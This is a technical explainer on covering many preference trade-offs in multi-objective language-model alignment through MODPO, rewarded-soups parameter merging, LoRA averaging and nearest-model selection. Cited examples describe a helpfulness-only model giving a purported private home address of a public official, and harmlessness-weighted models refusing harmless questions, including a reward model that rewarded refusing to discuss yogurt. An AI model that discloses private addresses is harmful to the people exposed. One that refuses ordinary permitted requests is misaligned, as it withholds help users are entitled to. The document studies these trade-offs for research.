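# Model merging, nearest-model selection and direct training for covering many preference trade-offs

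## What is a preference trade-off, and why not train a model for each one?

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model towards several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. These goals often favour the same answer, but when they conflict, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Different users and products need different balances. Standard methods fix the balance before training, so each new balance requires another training run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to cover many balances with a few trained models.

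A request for the Secretary of State's home address shows how helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put this request to models they had trained with different weights on the two goals. The model with all its weight on helpfulness named Mike Pompeo and gave what it presented as his private address. The model with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness gave a public office address in Sacramento and a link to the website of California's Secretary of State. The model with 0.1 on helpfulness declined because the address is private. Which answer is best depends on how bad a breach of privacy is compared with leaving a request unanswered.

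The same shift appears on milder questions. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all weight on helpfulness, the reply was a list of species. With equal weights, it was a similar list with a reminder about licences and local law. With all weight on harmlessness, it was an outright refusal.

Some pairs of objectives conflict much more often than others. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured this with the conflict rate, the share of jointly labelled response pairs in which the labels for two objectives favour different responses. In HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 2.7% of pairs, and every weighting in the main experiments produced a model that improved on both. Helpfulness and concision conflicted on 77.4%, and the models traded one for the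 other. However, the conflict rate does not always predict whether a model can improve on both objectives. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, the rate was below 20% for all three pairs tested, but no model improved on both objectives, though long and repetitive responses strongly confounded this result.

### Rewards, weights and the scalarized objective

A reward function $r_i(x,y)$ assigns a number to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with one function for each goal. Developers usually obtain each function by fitting a model to comparisons in which annotators pick which of two responses does better on the goal. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that annotators pick $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The fitted function only approximates the goal and can score responses wrongly. Lee and colleagues found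 that their harmlessness reward model rewarded refusals to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, while another harmlessness model, which they had not used in training, penalized the same refusals.

Preference weights $w=(w_1,\dots,w_m)$ are non-negative numbers that sum to one and say how much each of the $m$ objectives counts. One setting of them is one trade-off. The scalarized objective turns the list of rewards into a single score for a model $\pi$:

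$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The expectation is over prompts and $\pi$'s responses to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before preference training, and the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. If $\beta$ were zero, training would push the model towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

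This objective has an exact solution. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it for a single reward, and putting the weighted sum $w\cdot r=\sum_i w_i r_i$ in place of that reward gives the optimum for any trade-off:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z_w(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms, solve for $w\cdot r$ and substitute the result into the objective. Two terms remain:

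$$J_w(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_w(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

The left-hand term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_w$. Any other model therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the address prompt has only three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta=0.1$. The rewards are invented.

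| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Probability at 0.9 on helpfulness | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | 1.0 | 0.0 | 87% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Office address | 0.7 | 0.8 | 13% | 86% | 25% |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1% | 7% | 75% |

The favoured answer changes twice as the weight moves. Raising $\beta$ to 1 weakens the effect. At equal weights, the office address then gets only 39%, and the other answers get 30% each.

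Nobody can compute $\pi_w$ this way for a real model, since $Z_w(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Training has to approximate it.

### Training at one fixed setting

Multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) optimizes the scalarized objective by trial and error. The developer trains a reward model for each goal and sets the weights $w$. The language model then writes responses to a batch of prompts, and each reward model scores them. The training code adds up the weighted scores and subtracts the KL penalty. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjusts the language model's parameters to make responses with higher totals more likely, and these steps repeat. Zhou and colleagues call the procedure unstable and resource-heavy, more so when the goals conflict.

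For a single reward, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) removed the need for reinforcement learning. DPO inverts the closed-form formula for the optimal model, which gives the reward in terms of that model's probabilities, up to the term $\beta\log Z(x)$. This term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. A developer can therefore put the model's log-probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss.

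Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization, or MODPO, is the extension of DPO that Zhou and colleagues proposed. It trains on comparisons for one objective, $k$, and brings in the others through reward models. The step from DPO is short. Since $w\cdot r$ is a sum, the reward for objective $k$ is $(w\cdot r-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i r_i)/w_k$. Replacing $w\cdot r$ by the model's log-probabilities, as DPO does, gives the loss

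$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_k}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,d_\theta-m_\phi}{w_k}\right)\right]$$

with

$$d_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},\qquad m_\phi=\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\big(r_i(x,y^+)-r_i(x,y^-)\big)$$

- $D_k$ is the set of comparisons for objective $k$, in which annotators preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$.
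- $d_\theta$ is how far training has shifted the model towards $y^+$ and away from $y^-$, relative to the reference model. Multiplying by $\beta$ converts the shift into units of reward.
- $m_\phi$ is the margin, the weighted amount by which the other objectives favour $y^+$. It is negative when they favour $y^-$.
- Dividing by $w_k$ puts what is left on the scale of objective $k$ alone, the scale on which the annotators made their choices.

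Suppose annotators chose $y^+$ over $y^-$ for helpfulness, both weights are 0.5, and $y^+$ scores 2 higher on helpfulness but 3 lower on harmlessness. The margin is $-1.5$. Averaged over many such comparisons, the loss is lowest when $\beta d_\theta=0.5\times 2-1.5=-0.5$, so training moves the model away from the response the annotators chose. With $w_k=1$, the margin is zero and the loss is plain DPO. The formula can't be used with $w_k=0$, so Tsoi and Dönmez loaded the adapter they had trained on harmlessness alone.

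MODPO and multi-objective RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but their results can differ in practice because the reward models are imperfect and the optimization is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on safety data relabelled by two known reward models. MODPO did at least as well overall, generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. They suggest that harmlessness is easy to achieve with reinforcement learning because the model only has to refuse. MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per model on the safety task, against 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF, and 9.4 against 34.0 on long-form question answering. The reward models for the margin need training only once, but the language model still needs a separate training run for every $w$.

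Most of this work trains LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For a frozen parameter matrix $W_0$, training learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model uses $W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. At rank 64, the value in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 524,000 numbers, 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. A developer can store one base model and a small adapter file for each trade-off, but still has to train every adapter.

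### Judging a collection of models

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The following example uses four models with invented average rewards and ignores the KL penalty.

| Model | Training weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
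| C | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | an older model | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B beats D on both counts, so D is off the front. A, B and C are on it.

Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) between the front and a fixed reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), the rectangles under A, B and C together cover $0.2\times0.9+0.5\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.57$, and D adds nothing. Hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable because papers choose the reference point differently. Lee and colleagues place it just below the worst scores of all the methods they compare, whereas *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

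Regret is the scalarized score of the directly trained model minus that of the reused model, at the same target weights. Suppose a user wants (0.6, 0.4), and a model trained at those weights would score 0.78 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness. Its weighted score would be $0.6\times0.78+0.4\times0.60=0.708$. At the same weights, B scores 0.700 and A scores 0.620, so the regret is 0.008 for serving B and 0.088 for serving A. Hypervolume does not measure this difference because it does not depend on which model each user receives. If the labels on A and C were swapped, the hypervolume would still be 0.57, but every user who asks for a helpful model would get a cautious one.

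Direct training also has a limit, because a weighted sum reaches only the convex part of a front, the part that bulges outwards. Suppose that A and C are available and that the best balanced model, E, scores 0.5 on each objective. Neither A nor C beats E on both objectives, so E is on the front. But at equal weights A and C each score 0.55 against E's 0.50, and at any other weights one of them scores even higher, so no setting of $w$ makes E the optimum. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a well-established limitation. *ParetoHqD* (2025) calls linear weighting fundamentally unsuitable when the true front is concave, since only the endpoints can then be optimal. It adds that a weighted sum can give the same score to outcomes that suit quite different preferences, as it does for A and C at equal weights.

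How much this matters depends on whether the provider can mix policies. A provider who tossed a coin between A and C for every prompt would average 0.55 on both objectives and beat E. Lee and colleagues note that if policies can mix in this way, the set of achievable averages is convex and weighted sums can reach every point on its front, though they call the assumption an idealization for any single set of parameters. Despite the better average, a user who wanted a moderate answer would get one extreme or the other.

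### Counting the training runs

The obvious way to serve everybody is to train a model at every point on a grid of weights. With a spacing of 0.1, each setting divides ten tenths among $m$ objectives, so there are $\binom{10+m-1}{m-1}$ settings. Lee and colleagues used 101.94 GPU hours on one 80-gigabyte A100 GPU setup for the eleven reinforcement learning runs for two objectives, about 9.3 each. The table extends that rate, and the 4.0 hours for MODPO on the safety task, to more objectives, on the optimistic assumption that a run takes no more GPU hours when there are more rewards to balance.

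| Objectives | Settings at spacing 0.1 | GPU hours at 9.3 per run | GPU hours at 4.0 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | about 100 | 44 |
| 3 | 66 | about 610 | 264 |
| 4 | 286 | about 2,650 | 1,144 |
| 5 | 1,001 | about 9,300 | 4,004 |

Those rates are for adapters on models of 7 billion parameters, and every entry would be higher for larger models. A cheaper training method would reduce every entry by the same factor but wouldn't change how fast the entries grow. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, also count evaluation and deployment as expenses, and each of the 1,001 models would need its own checks before release.

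A coarser grid needs fewer training runs, but it could miss the best model for some trade-offs. Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in the preference weights can change the best model considerably, so they say the grid has to be fine and the approach does not scale.

Instead of training a model for each trade-off, merging and nearest-model selection start from a few anchor models, each trained at one setting of the preference weights. Merging takes a weighted average of the anchors' parameters to make a new model without further training. Rame and colleagues applied it to models trained on one reward each. Nearest-model selection uses the anchor whose preference weights are closest to the target, without changing it.

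## How does merging make a model for a trade-off nobody trained?

Merging averages each parameter in one anchor with the corresponding parameter in the other, across billions of parameters. The result has the same architecture and size as each anchor, so running it takes no more compute. The arithmetic doesn't refer to helpfulness or harmlessness, and it isn't obvious that the average of a helpful model and a harmless one should act as a compromise between them, or even write coherent text.

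### The rewarded soups recipe

Rame and colleagues introduced the method for this purpose in 2023 and called it rewarded soups. The name comes from model soups, an older technique that averages models trained for the same goal with different hyperparameters. Rewarded soups averages models trained for different goals:

1. Start from one model that has already gone through pre-training and instruction tuning.
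2. Make one copy for each of the $m$ rewards, and train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward alone. The runs exchange nothing, so they can take place on separate machines.
3. Average the resulting parameters, $\theta_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$, using merging coefficients $\lambda_i$ that are non-negative and sum to one.
4. Choose $\lambda$ for the user at hand. Either set it equal to the preference weights $w$, or try many values, score each merged model on validation prompts with the user's weighted reward, and keep the best.

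Trying many values of $\lambda$ requires generating and scoring text, but no training. Both ways of choosing $\lambda$ came close to the best available merge in Rame and colleagues' image-captioning experiments. The two methods still differ, because $w$ weights rewards and $\lambda$ weights parameters.

One experiment used news summaries, with one anchor trained for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the article. For a report about vigilantes in Malawi who hunted supposed vampires, the completeness anchor mentioned the killings and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. As $\lambda$ moved towards the faithfulness anchor, the summaries dropped details. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the summary no longer mentioned the no-go zones, and the faithfulness anchor wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. The merged models' summaries stayed grammatical.

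### Merging the two closest anchors

The anchors in rewarded soups sit at the extremes, each with all its weight on one reward. A developer who has also trained models at mixed settings can merge just the two on either side of the target. With two objectives, a single number $w$, the weight on one of them, describes the trade-off. Tsoi and Dönmez take the closest trained weights below and above the target, $w_\ell<w^*<w_u$, and set

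$$\lambda=\frac{w^*-w_\ell}{w_u-w_\ell},\qquad \theta_{\text{merge}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_\ell+\lambda\,\theta_u$$

With anchors at 0.5 and 0.8 and a target of 0.6, $\lambda=0.1/0.3=1/3$, so the merged model is two thirds of the 0.5 anchor and one third of the 0.8 anchor. Averaging the anchors' preference weights in the same proportions gives the target, $\tfrac23\times0.5+\tfrac13\times0.8=0.6$.

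The formula assumes that parameters change linearly with preference weights. Tsoi and Dönmez call it an interpolation heuristic because it never evaluates the training objective at $w^*$, and they tested it only at midpoints, where $\lambda=0.5$. It also needs more anchors than rewarded soups, which would need two for two objectives, while Tsoi and Dönmez trained six. With three objectives, a target usually lies inside a triangle of anchors rather than on a line between two, so the merge needs at least three.

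### Averaging LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters complicate the averaging, because they store $B$ and $A$ separately while the model uses the product $BA$. (The constant $\alpha/r$ multiplies everything below and is left out.) Averaging the parameters of the full models means averaging the products:

$$(1-\lambda)B_1A_1+\lambda B_2A_2$$

It is easier to average the stored matrices and multiply afterwards, but this produces a different update, which *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) writes out:

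$$B_\lambda A_\lambda=(1-\lambda)^2B_1A_1+\lambda^2B_2A_2+\lambda(1-\lambda)\,(B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, each anchor's own update gets a weight of one quarter instead of one half. The remaining weight goes to cross terms, which pair one anchor's $B$ with the other's $A$, though no training run used them together. $A$ compresses the layer's input into a short vector and $B$ expands it again. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees one anchor's $B$ is suited to the vectors that the other's $A$ produces.

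In an extreme case, averaging the stored matrices erases the training. Flipping the sign of both $B$ and $A$ leaves their product unchanged, so two adapters that differ only in this way are the same model. Averaging their products gives that model again, but averaging their stored matrices gives zero.

Subtracting the second formula from the first shows how large the error is in general:

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,(B_2-B_1)(A_2-A_1)$$

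The error is small when the two adapters have similar matrices, and it is zero when they share the same $A$ or the same $B$. It should therefore be smaller for adapters that started from the same random $A$ and were trained for similar trade-offs than for adapters from unrelated runs. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the matrices separately lowered performance by more than 10% on average for adapters that had learned distinct features. Tsoi and Dönmez merged their adapters "tensor by tensor", which, read literally, means averaging the stored matrices. They used one training seed for all the anchors in that study, so the error may have been modest, but they do not report a comparison with averaged products.

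Averaging the products can combine two rank-64 updates into one of rank 128, which does not fit in an adapter of the original size. A developer can keep the combined update exactly by adding it to the base model's parameters, or by stacking the matrices side by side into an adapter of twice the rank. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes a third option, which compresses the averaged update to the original rank using truncated singular value decomposition. This gives the closest approximation that an adapter of that size can hold.

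### Two working hypotheses

Rame and colleagues state two conditions under which rewarded soups would work, and they call both working hypotheses because neither has a general proof. The first is linear mode connectivity. For every reward $k$ and every choice of merging coefficients,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_iR_k(\theta_i)$$

where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average reward of the model with parameters $\theta$. If one anchor scores 0.9 on helpfulness and the other 0.3, their even merge has to score at least 0.6.

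The second hypothesis is Pareto optimality, meaning that the merged models together reach every point on the Pareto front. If it holds, then for any preference weights there is some $\lambda$ whose merge is as good as the best model training could find, though the result gives no formula for that $\lambda$.

Linear mode connectivity is the weaker of the two hypotheses. It only requires a merge to score at least as well as the average of its anchors, so a merge can satisfy it and still do worse at the target weights than one of the anchors does unchanged, or fall well short of direct training. The second hypothesis is harder to test because nobody knows the true front of a language model, so Rame and colleagues used directly trained models as a stand-in. In image captioning, they improved the front by adding an anchor trained on an equal mix of the two rewards, which they acknowledge as a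 limitation of the second hypothesis.

### Why the anchors need a common origin

The numbering of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so averaging the parameters of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units can compute $v_1\max(0,u_1x)+v_2\max(0,u_2x)$. With $u=(1,-1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$, the output is always $x$. Swapping the two units gives $u=(-1,1)$ and $v=(-1,1)$, and the output is still $x$. But the average of the two networks has every parameter equal to zero, so its output is zero for every input.

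Anchors that start from the same pre-trained model avoid this as long as each unit keeps roughly the role it had at the start. Rame and colleagues say that this shared initialization is the main condition for linear mode connectivity, and that the connectivity does not hold for networks trained from scratch. They argue that pre-training keeps the parameters from drifting apart later. They expect the connectivity to weaken when rewards are strongly opposed, because such rewards pull the anchors further apart.

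Evidence from simulated robots suggests that a common starting point is not enough for merging to work. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a small test on a running cheetah with two goals. Two policies had the same initialization and were trained for similar trade-offs, weighted 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6, but interpolating between them did not give adequate compromises. Similar preference weights therefore do not ensure similar parameters, which merging between neighbours relies on.

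Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025), in *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured the distances between the parameters of policies for a simulated swimmer. Two policies trained independently under different preference weights were far apart, even after allowing for renumbered units. Briefly retraining the first policy under the second one's preference weights hardly changed its parameters but brought its rewards much closer to the second policy's. Their method uses this by moving along the line from a policy to its retrained version and shifting the preference weights in proportion. It then briefly trains each promising candidate further, so unlike merging, it requires training. These are small control policies, not language models, but the result suggests making neighbouring anchors by continuing one run from another.

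### When rewards are quadratic in the parameters

Near its peak, a smooth reward looks like an upside-down parabola, and for parabolas the best merge can be worked out exactly. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and the rewards are

$$R_i(\theta)=-\tfrac12h_i(\theta-\theta_i)^2,\qquad \theta_1=0,\;\theta_2=1,\;h_1=1,\;h_2=4$$

Each anchor maximizes its own reward. The curvature $h_i$ sets how fast the reward falls as the parameter moves away from that anchor, so the second reward is four times as sensitive as the first. The merged parameter is $(1-\lambda)\times0+\lambda\times1=\lambda$. With equal preference weights, the scores are as follows.

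| Model | $\theta$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Merge with $\lambda=w=0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.3125 |
| Best merge | 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Second anchor | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

The merge that uses the preference weights as its merging weights performs worse than the second anchor alone. Both working hypotheses still hold here, since the merge beats the average of its anchors on each reward and every Pareto-optimal value of $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The only mistake was the choice of $\lambda$, which a search on validation data would have corrected.

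To find the best $\lambda$ in general, let $w$ be the weight on the second reward and set the derivative of the weighted score to zero:

$$-(1-w)h_1\lambda+w\,h_2(1-\lambda)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda^*=\frac{w\,h_2}{(1-w)h_1+w\,h_2}$$

So the right coefficient for each anchor is proportional to its preference weight times its reward's curvature, as Rame and colleagues also prove for any number of rewards. At equal preference weights, $\lambda=0.5$ scores worse than the second anchor whenever $h_2$ is more than three times $h_1$. Such a difference in curvature can come from the scale of the rewards alone. Multiplying a reward by four multiplies its curvature by four without moving its peak, so the best merge changes even though the anchor stays the same.

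The choice of $\lambda$ needs much less care when the anchors are closer together. In the same example, direct training at weight $w$ gives $\theta=4w/(1+3w)$, which is 0.857 for a target of 0.6. Merging the two single-reward anchors with $\lambda=0.6$ gives 0.6, with a regret of 0.093. Merging the anchors trained at 0.5 and 0.8 (parameters 0.800 and 0.941) with $\lambda=1/3$ gives 0.847, with a regret of 0.00014. The directly trained models lie on a curved path, and a straight line fits a short stretch of it far better than the whole. Halving the gap between anchors cuts the error in $\theta$ to about a quarter and the regret to about a sixteenth, provided that the trained parameters change smoothly with the weights.

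A real model has many parameters, and the curvature $h_i$ becomes a matrix $H_i$:

$$R_i(\theta)=-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_i)^\top H_i(\theta-\theta_i),\qquad \theta^*_w=\Big(\sum_iw_iH_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_iw_iH_i\theta_i$$

This is still a weighted average of the anchors, but the weights are now matrices, while merging uses only one number per anchor. If the matrices are all multiples of one another, each reduces to a single number and some merge reaches the optimum exactly. For two anchors with $\delta=\theta_2-\theta_1$, the optimum lies on the line between them exactly when $H_1\delta$ and $H_2\delta$ point in the same direction. Otherwise, no choice of $\lambda$ can reach it.

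*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two parameters. The first reward is $-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2$ and the second is $-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$. The scores in the table follow from these formulas at equal preference weights.

| Model | $(x,y)$ | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| First anchor | (1, 1) | −10 |
| Second anchor | (3, −1) | −4 |
| Merge with $\lambda=0.5$ | (2, 0) | −3.5 |
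| Best merge, $\lambda\approx0.71$ | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Merge of anchors trained at (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) | (2, −0.58) | −2.601 |
| Direct training | (2, −0.6) | −2.6 |

The two rewards are equally sensitive to $x$, so the best $x$ is halfway between the anchors. The second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$, so the best $y$ is 80% of the way to the second anchor. Merging uses one $\lambda$ for both parameters, and the best single value is 71%. Training the anchors on mixed rewards nearly closes the gap because both then lie close to the target. Another remedy, which Rame and colleagues mention, is a separate merging coefficient for each parameter, but the curvatures are hard to estimate for a network with billions of parameters.

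Rame and colleagues also bound the loss for two rewards when each parameter affects the rewards separately, as in this example. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any one parameter, and suppose each reward drops by $\Delta$ between its own anchor and the other one. At equal preference weights, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{loss of the best merge}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2$$

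The bound is zero for $M=1$, about 3% of $\Delta$ for $M=2$ and 17% for $M=10$, and it never exceeds 25%. The authors expect $M$ to grow as the rewards become more diverse. The bound assumes the best $\lambda$, so it does not cover a merge that uses the preference weights as $\lambda$.

### When logits are linear in the parameters

There is a second ideal case in which copying the preference weights is exactly right. It uses the KL penalty, which the quadratic rewards above left out. Suppose the policy has the form

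$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of features of the response. The logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, are then linear in $\theta$. Suppose also that each reward is a weighted sum of the same features, $r_i=a_i\cdot\phi$.

The closed-form optimum from the previous section has this same shape, with the reward divided by $\beta$ in the exponent. Training on reward $i$ alone therefore gives $\theta_i=a_i/\beta$, and training on the weighted sum gives

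$$\theta_w=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_iw_ia_i=\sum_iw_i\theta_i$$

This is the merge with $\lambda=w$. There is nothing to search for and no regret, however far apart the anchors are.

In the address example from the previous section, suppose the model has one parameter per answer, equal to that answer's logit. With $\beta=0.1$, the helpfulness anchor has logits of 10, 7 and 0 for the home address, the office address and the refusal, and the harmlessness anchor has 0, 8 and 10. Averaging the anchors' parameters equally gives logits of 5, 7.5 and 5, or probabilities of 7%, 86% and 7%, the same as direct training at equal weights. The merged model usually gives the office address because its logit is fairly high in both anchors, even though neither anchor gives it more than 12% of the time. Choosing between the anchors by coin toss would produce it only 8% of the time.

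The KL penalty explains why the two ideal cases seem to give different answers about whether $\lambda$ should equal $w$. With the penalty included, the shortfall from each objective's optimum is $\beta$ times a divergence, as derived in the previous section. For small parameter changes, this divergence is a quadratic whose curvature is the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the output probabilities respond to the parameters. The matrix depends on the policy and not on the reward, so when the anchors are close together, every objective has nearly the same curvature. When the curvatures are equal, $\lambda=w$ is best in the quadratic case too.

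### What fails in a deep network

A transformer's logits are approximately linear in its parameters only over short distances. Rame and colleagues use this to show that merging parameters approximates averaging the anchors' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the anchors. The log-linear result is therefore a reasonable guide for anchors that stay close, but a poor one if long training or opposed rewards have moved them far apart.

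Language models also generate one token at a time, while the exact result applies to whole responses. The correct probability for the next token depends on a sum of exponentiated rewards over every possible continuation, and the sum for a mix of objectives is not, in general, the average of the sums for each objective. Even a model whose token logits were perfectly linear would therefore be only approximately right.

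The exact result also assumes that the policy can represent the rewards, but a reward model is itself a large network, and a low-rank adapter can express only some changes to the base model. Every anchor must also be trained to its optimum with the same $\beta$ and reference model. In practice, developers stop training early or keep the checkpoint with the best validation loss, so two runs can stop at different distances from their optima.

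*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes combining the anchors' output probabilities instead of their parameters, shows that these failures can rule out a perfect merge. Under the usual KL penalty and most alternatives, the optimal policy may not be any merge of the anchors. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a counterexample with a two-layer network and three possible outputs. At preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal output probabilities are about 23%, 32% and 45%, and no average of the anchors' parameters produces them. The example disproves a general guarantee, but because the network is artificial, it doesn't show how much a real language model would lose.

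*Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023) traces the error of a parameter average to gradient mismatch, the difference between each objective's gradient at its own anchor and at the directly trained model. If the gradients barely change between the two models, the average should be reasonably accurate. A developer can't measure this mismatch without doing the direct training that merging is meant to avoid, so the practical check is to generate text with the merged model and score it.

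## How does nearest-model selection work, and how much does it lose?

If the anchors have training weights in a set $G$ and a user's target weights are $v$, nearest-model selection serves the anchor trained at

$$w_{\text{near}}=\arg\min_{w\in G}\lVert w-v\rVert$$

With two objectives, the distance is the difference between two numbers. The rule needs a tie-break for targets halfway between two anchors. Tsoi and Dönmez break ties towards the lower weight, which in their setup means less weight on helpfulness. Their six anchors were at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and their targets were at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every target was therefore a tie, and the tie-break always selected the anchor just below it.

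With three or more objectives, the choice of anchor can also depend on how the developer measures distance. Suppose the target is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the anchors are at (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.68, 0.12, 0.20). The first anchor is closer in straight-line distance (0.245 against 0.255), but the second is closer by the sum of absolute differences (0.36 against 0.40).

### Choosing by weights or by scores

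Best-score selection serves the anchor with the highest scalarized objective $J_v(\pi)$ at the target. A developer generates responses with each anchor, scores them with every reward model, and records the anchor's average rewards and its KL divergence from the reference model. The developer does this only once, and it takes no training. An anchor's score at any target is then a weighted sum of its recorded numbers. With six anchors and two objectives, there are eighteen numbers in total. Kim and colleagues measured each of their HelpSteer models on 400 responses, four for each of 100 prompts.

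The two rules can pick different models even when training has gone well. This example uses invented rewards and ignores the KL penalty.

| Anchor's training weights | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score at target (0.65, 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.690 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.733 |

Nearest-model selection picks the first anchor because its helpfulness weight is 0.15 from the target, while the second anchor's is 0.25 away. Best-score selection picks the second anchor because it is much more harmless and only slightly less helpful. Each anchor scores higher than the other at its own training weights. The two rules disagree for every target helpfulness weight between 0.60 and about 0.73.

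Best-score selection can't do worse than nearest-model selection on the measured score, but that score may not match what the user wanted. Tsoi and Dönmez report each anchor's average reward for helpfulness and average cost, where a lower cost means a more harmless model. For a target of 0.7, the natural score is 0.7 times the reward minus 0.3 times the cost. The 0.6 anchor, which they served, scores 0.17, and the 0.8 anchor scores 0.53. The 1.0 anchor, which was trained with no weight on harmlessness, scores highest at 1.98. When the score is recalculated for other targets, the all-harmlessness anchor scores highest below about 0.58, the all-helpfulness anchor above about 0.60, and the 0.2 anchor between those values. The anchors at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 never score highest.

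So almost every user who asked for a compromise would get an extreme model. This calculation leaves out the KL penalty, which might have counted against the extreme models. The scores also come from the Beaver reward and cost models, whereas training used preference pairs and a separate margin model. Even so, a developer who wants these users to get moderate models should check which anchors best-score selection would ever choose.

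### Regret as a gap below a convex curve

Write $r(\pi)$ for the list of a model's average rewards and $f(\pi)$ for its KL penalty, including the factor $\beta$. The scalarized objective is then

$$J_v(\pi)=v\cdot r(\pi)-f(\pi)$$

For a fixed model, $r(\pi)$ and $f(\pi)$ don't change with the target, so the score is affine in $v$. With two objectives, plotting the score against the weight gives a straight line for each model. The best achievable score, $\mathrm{opt}(v)=\max_\pi J_v(\pi)$, is the height of the highest line at each $v$. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, which Kim and colleagues use in their proofs.

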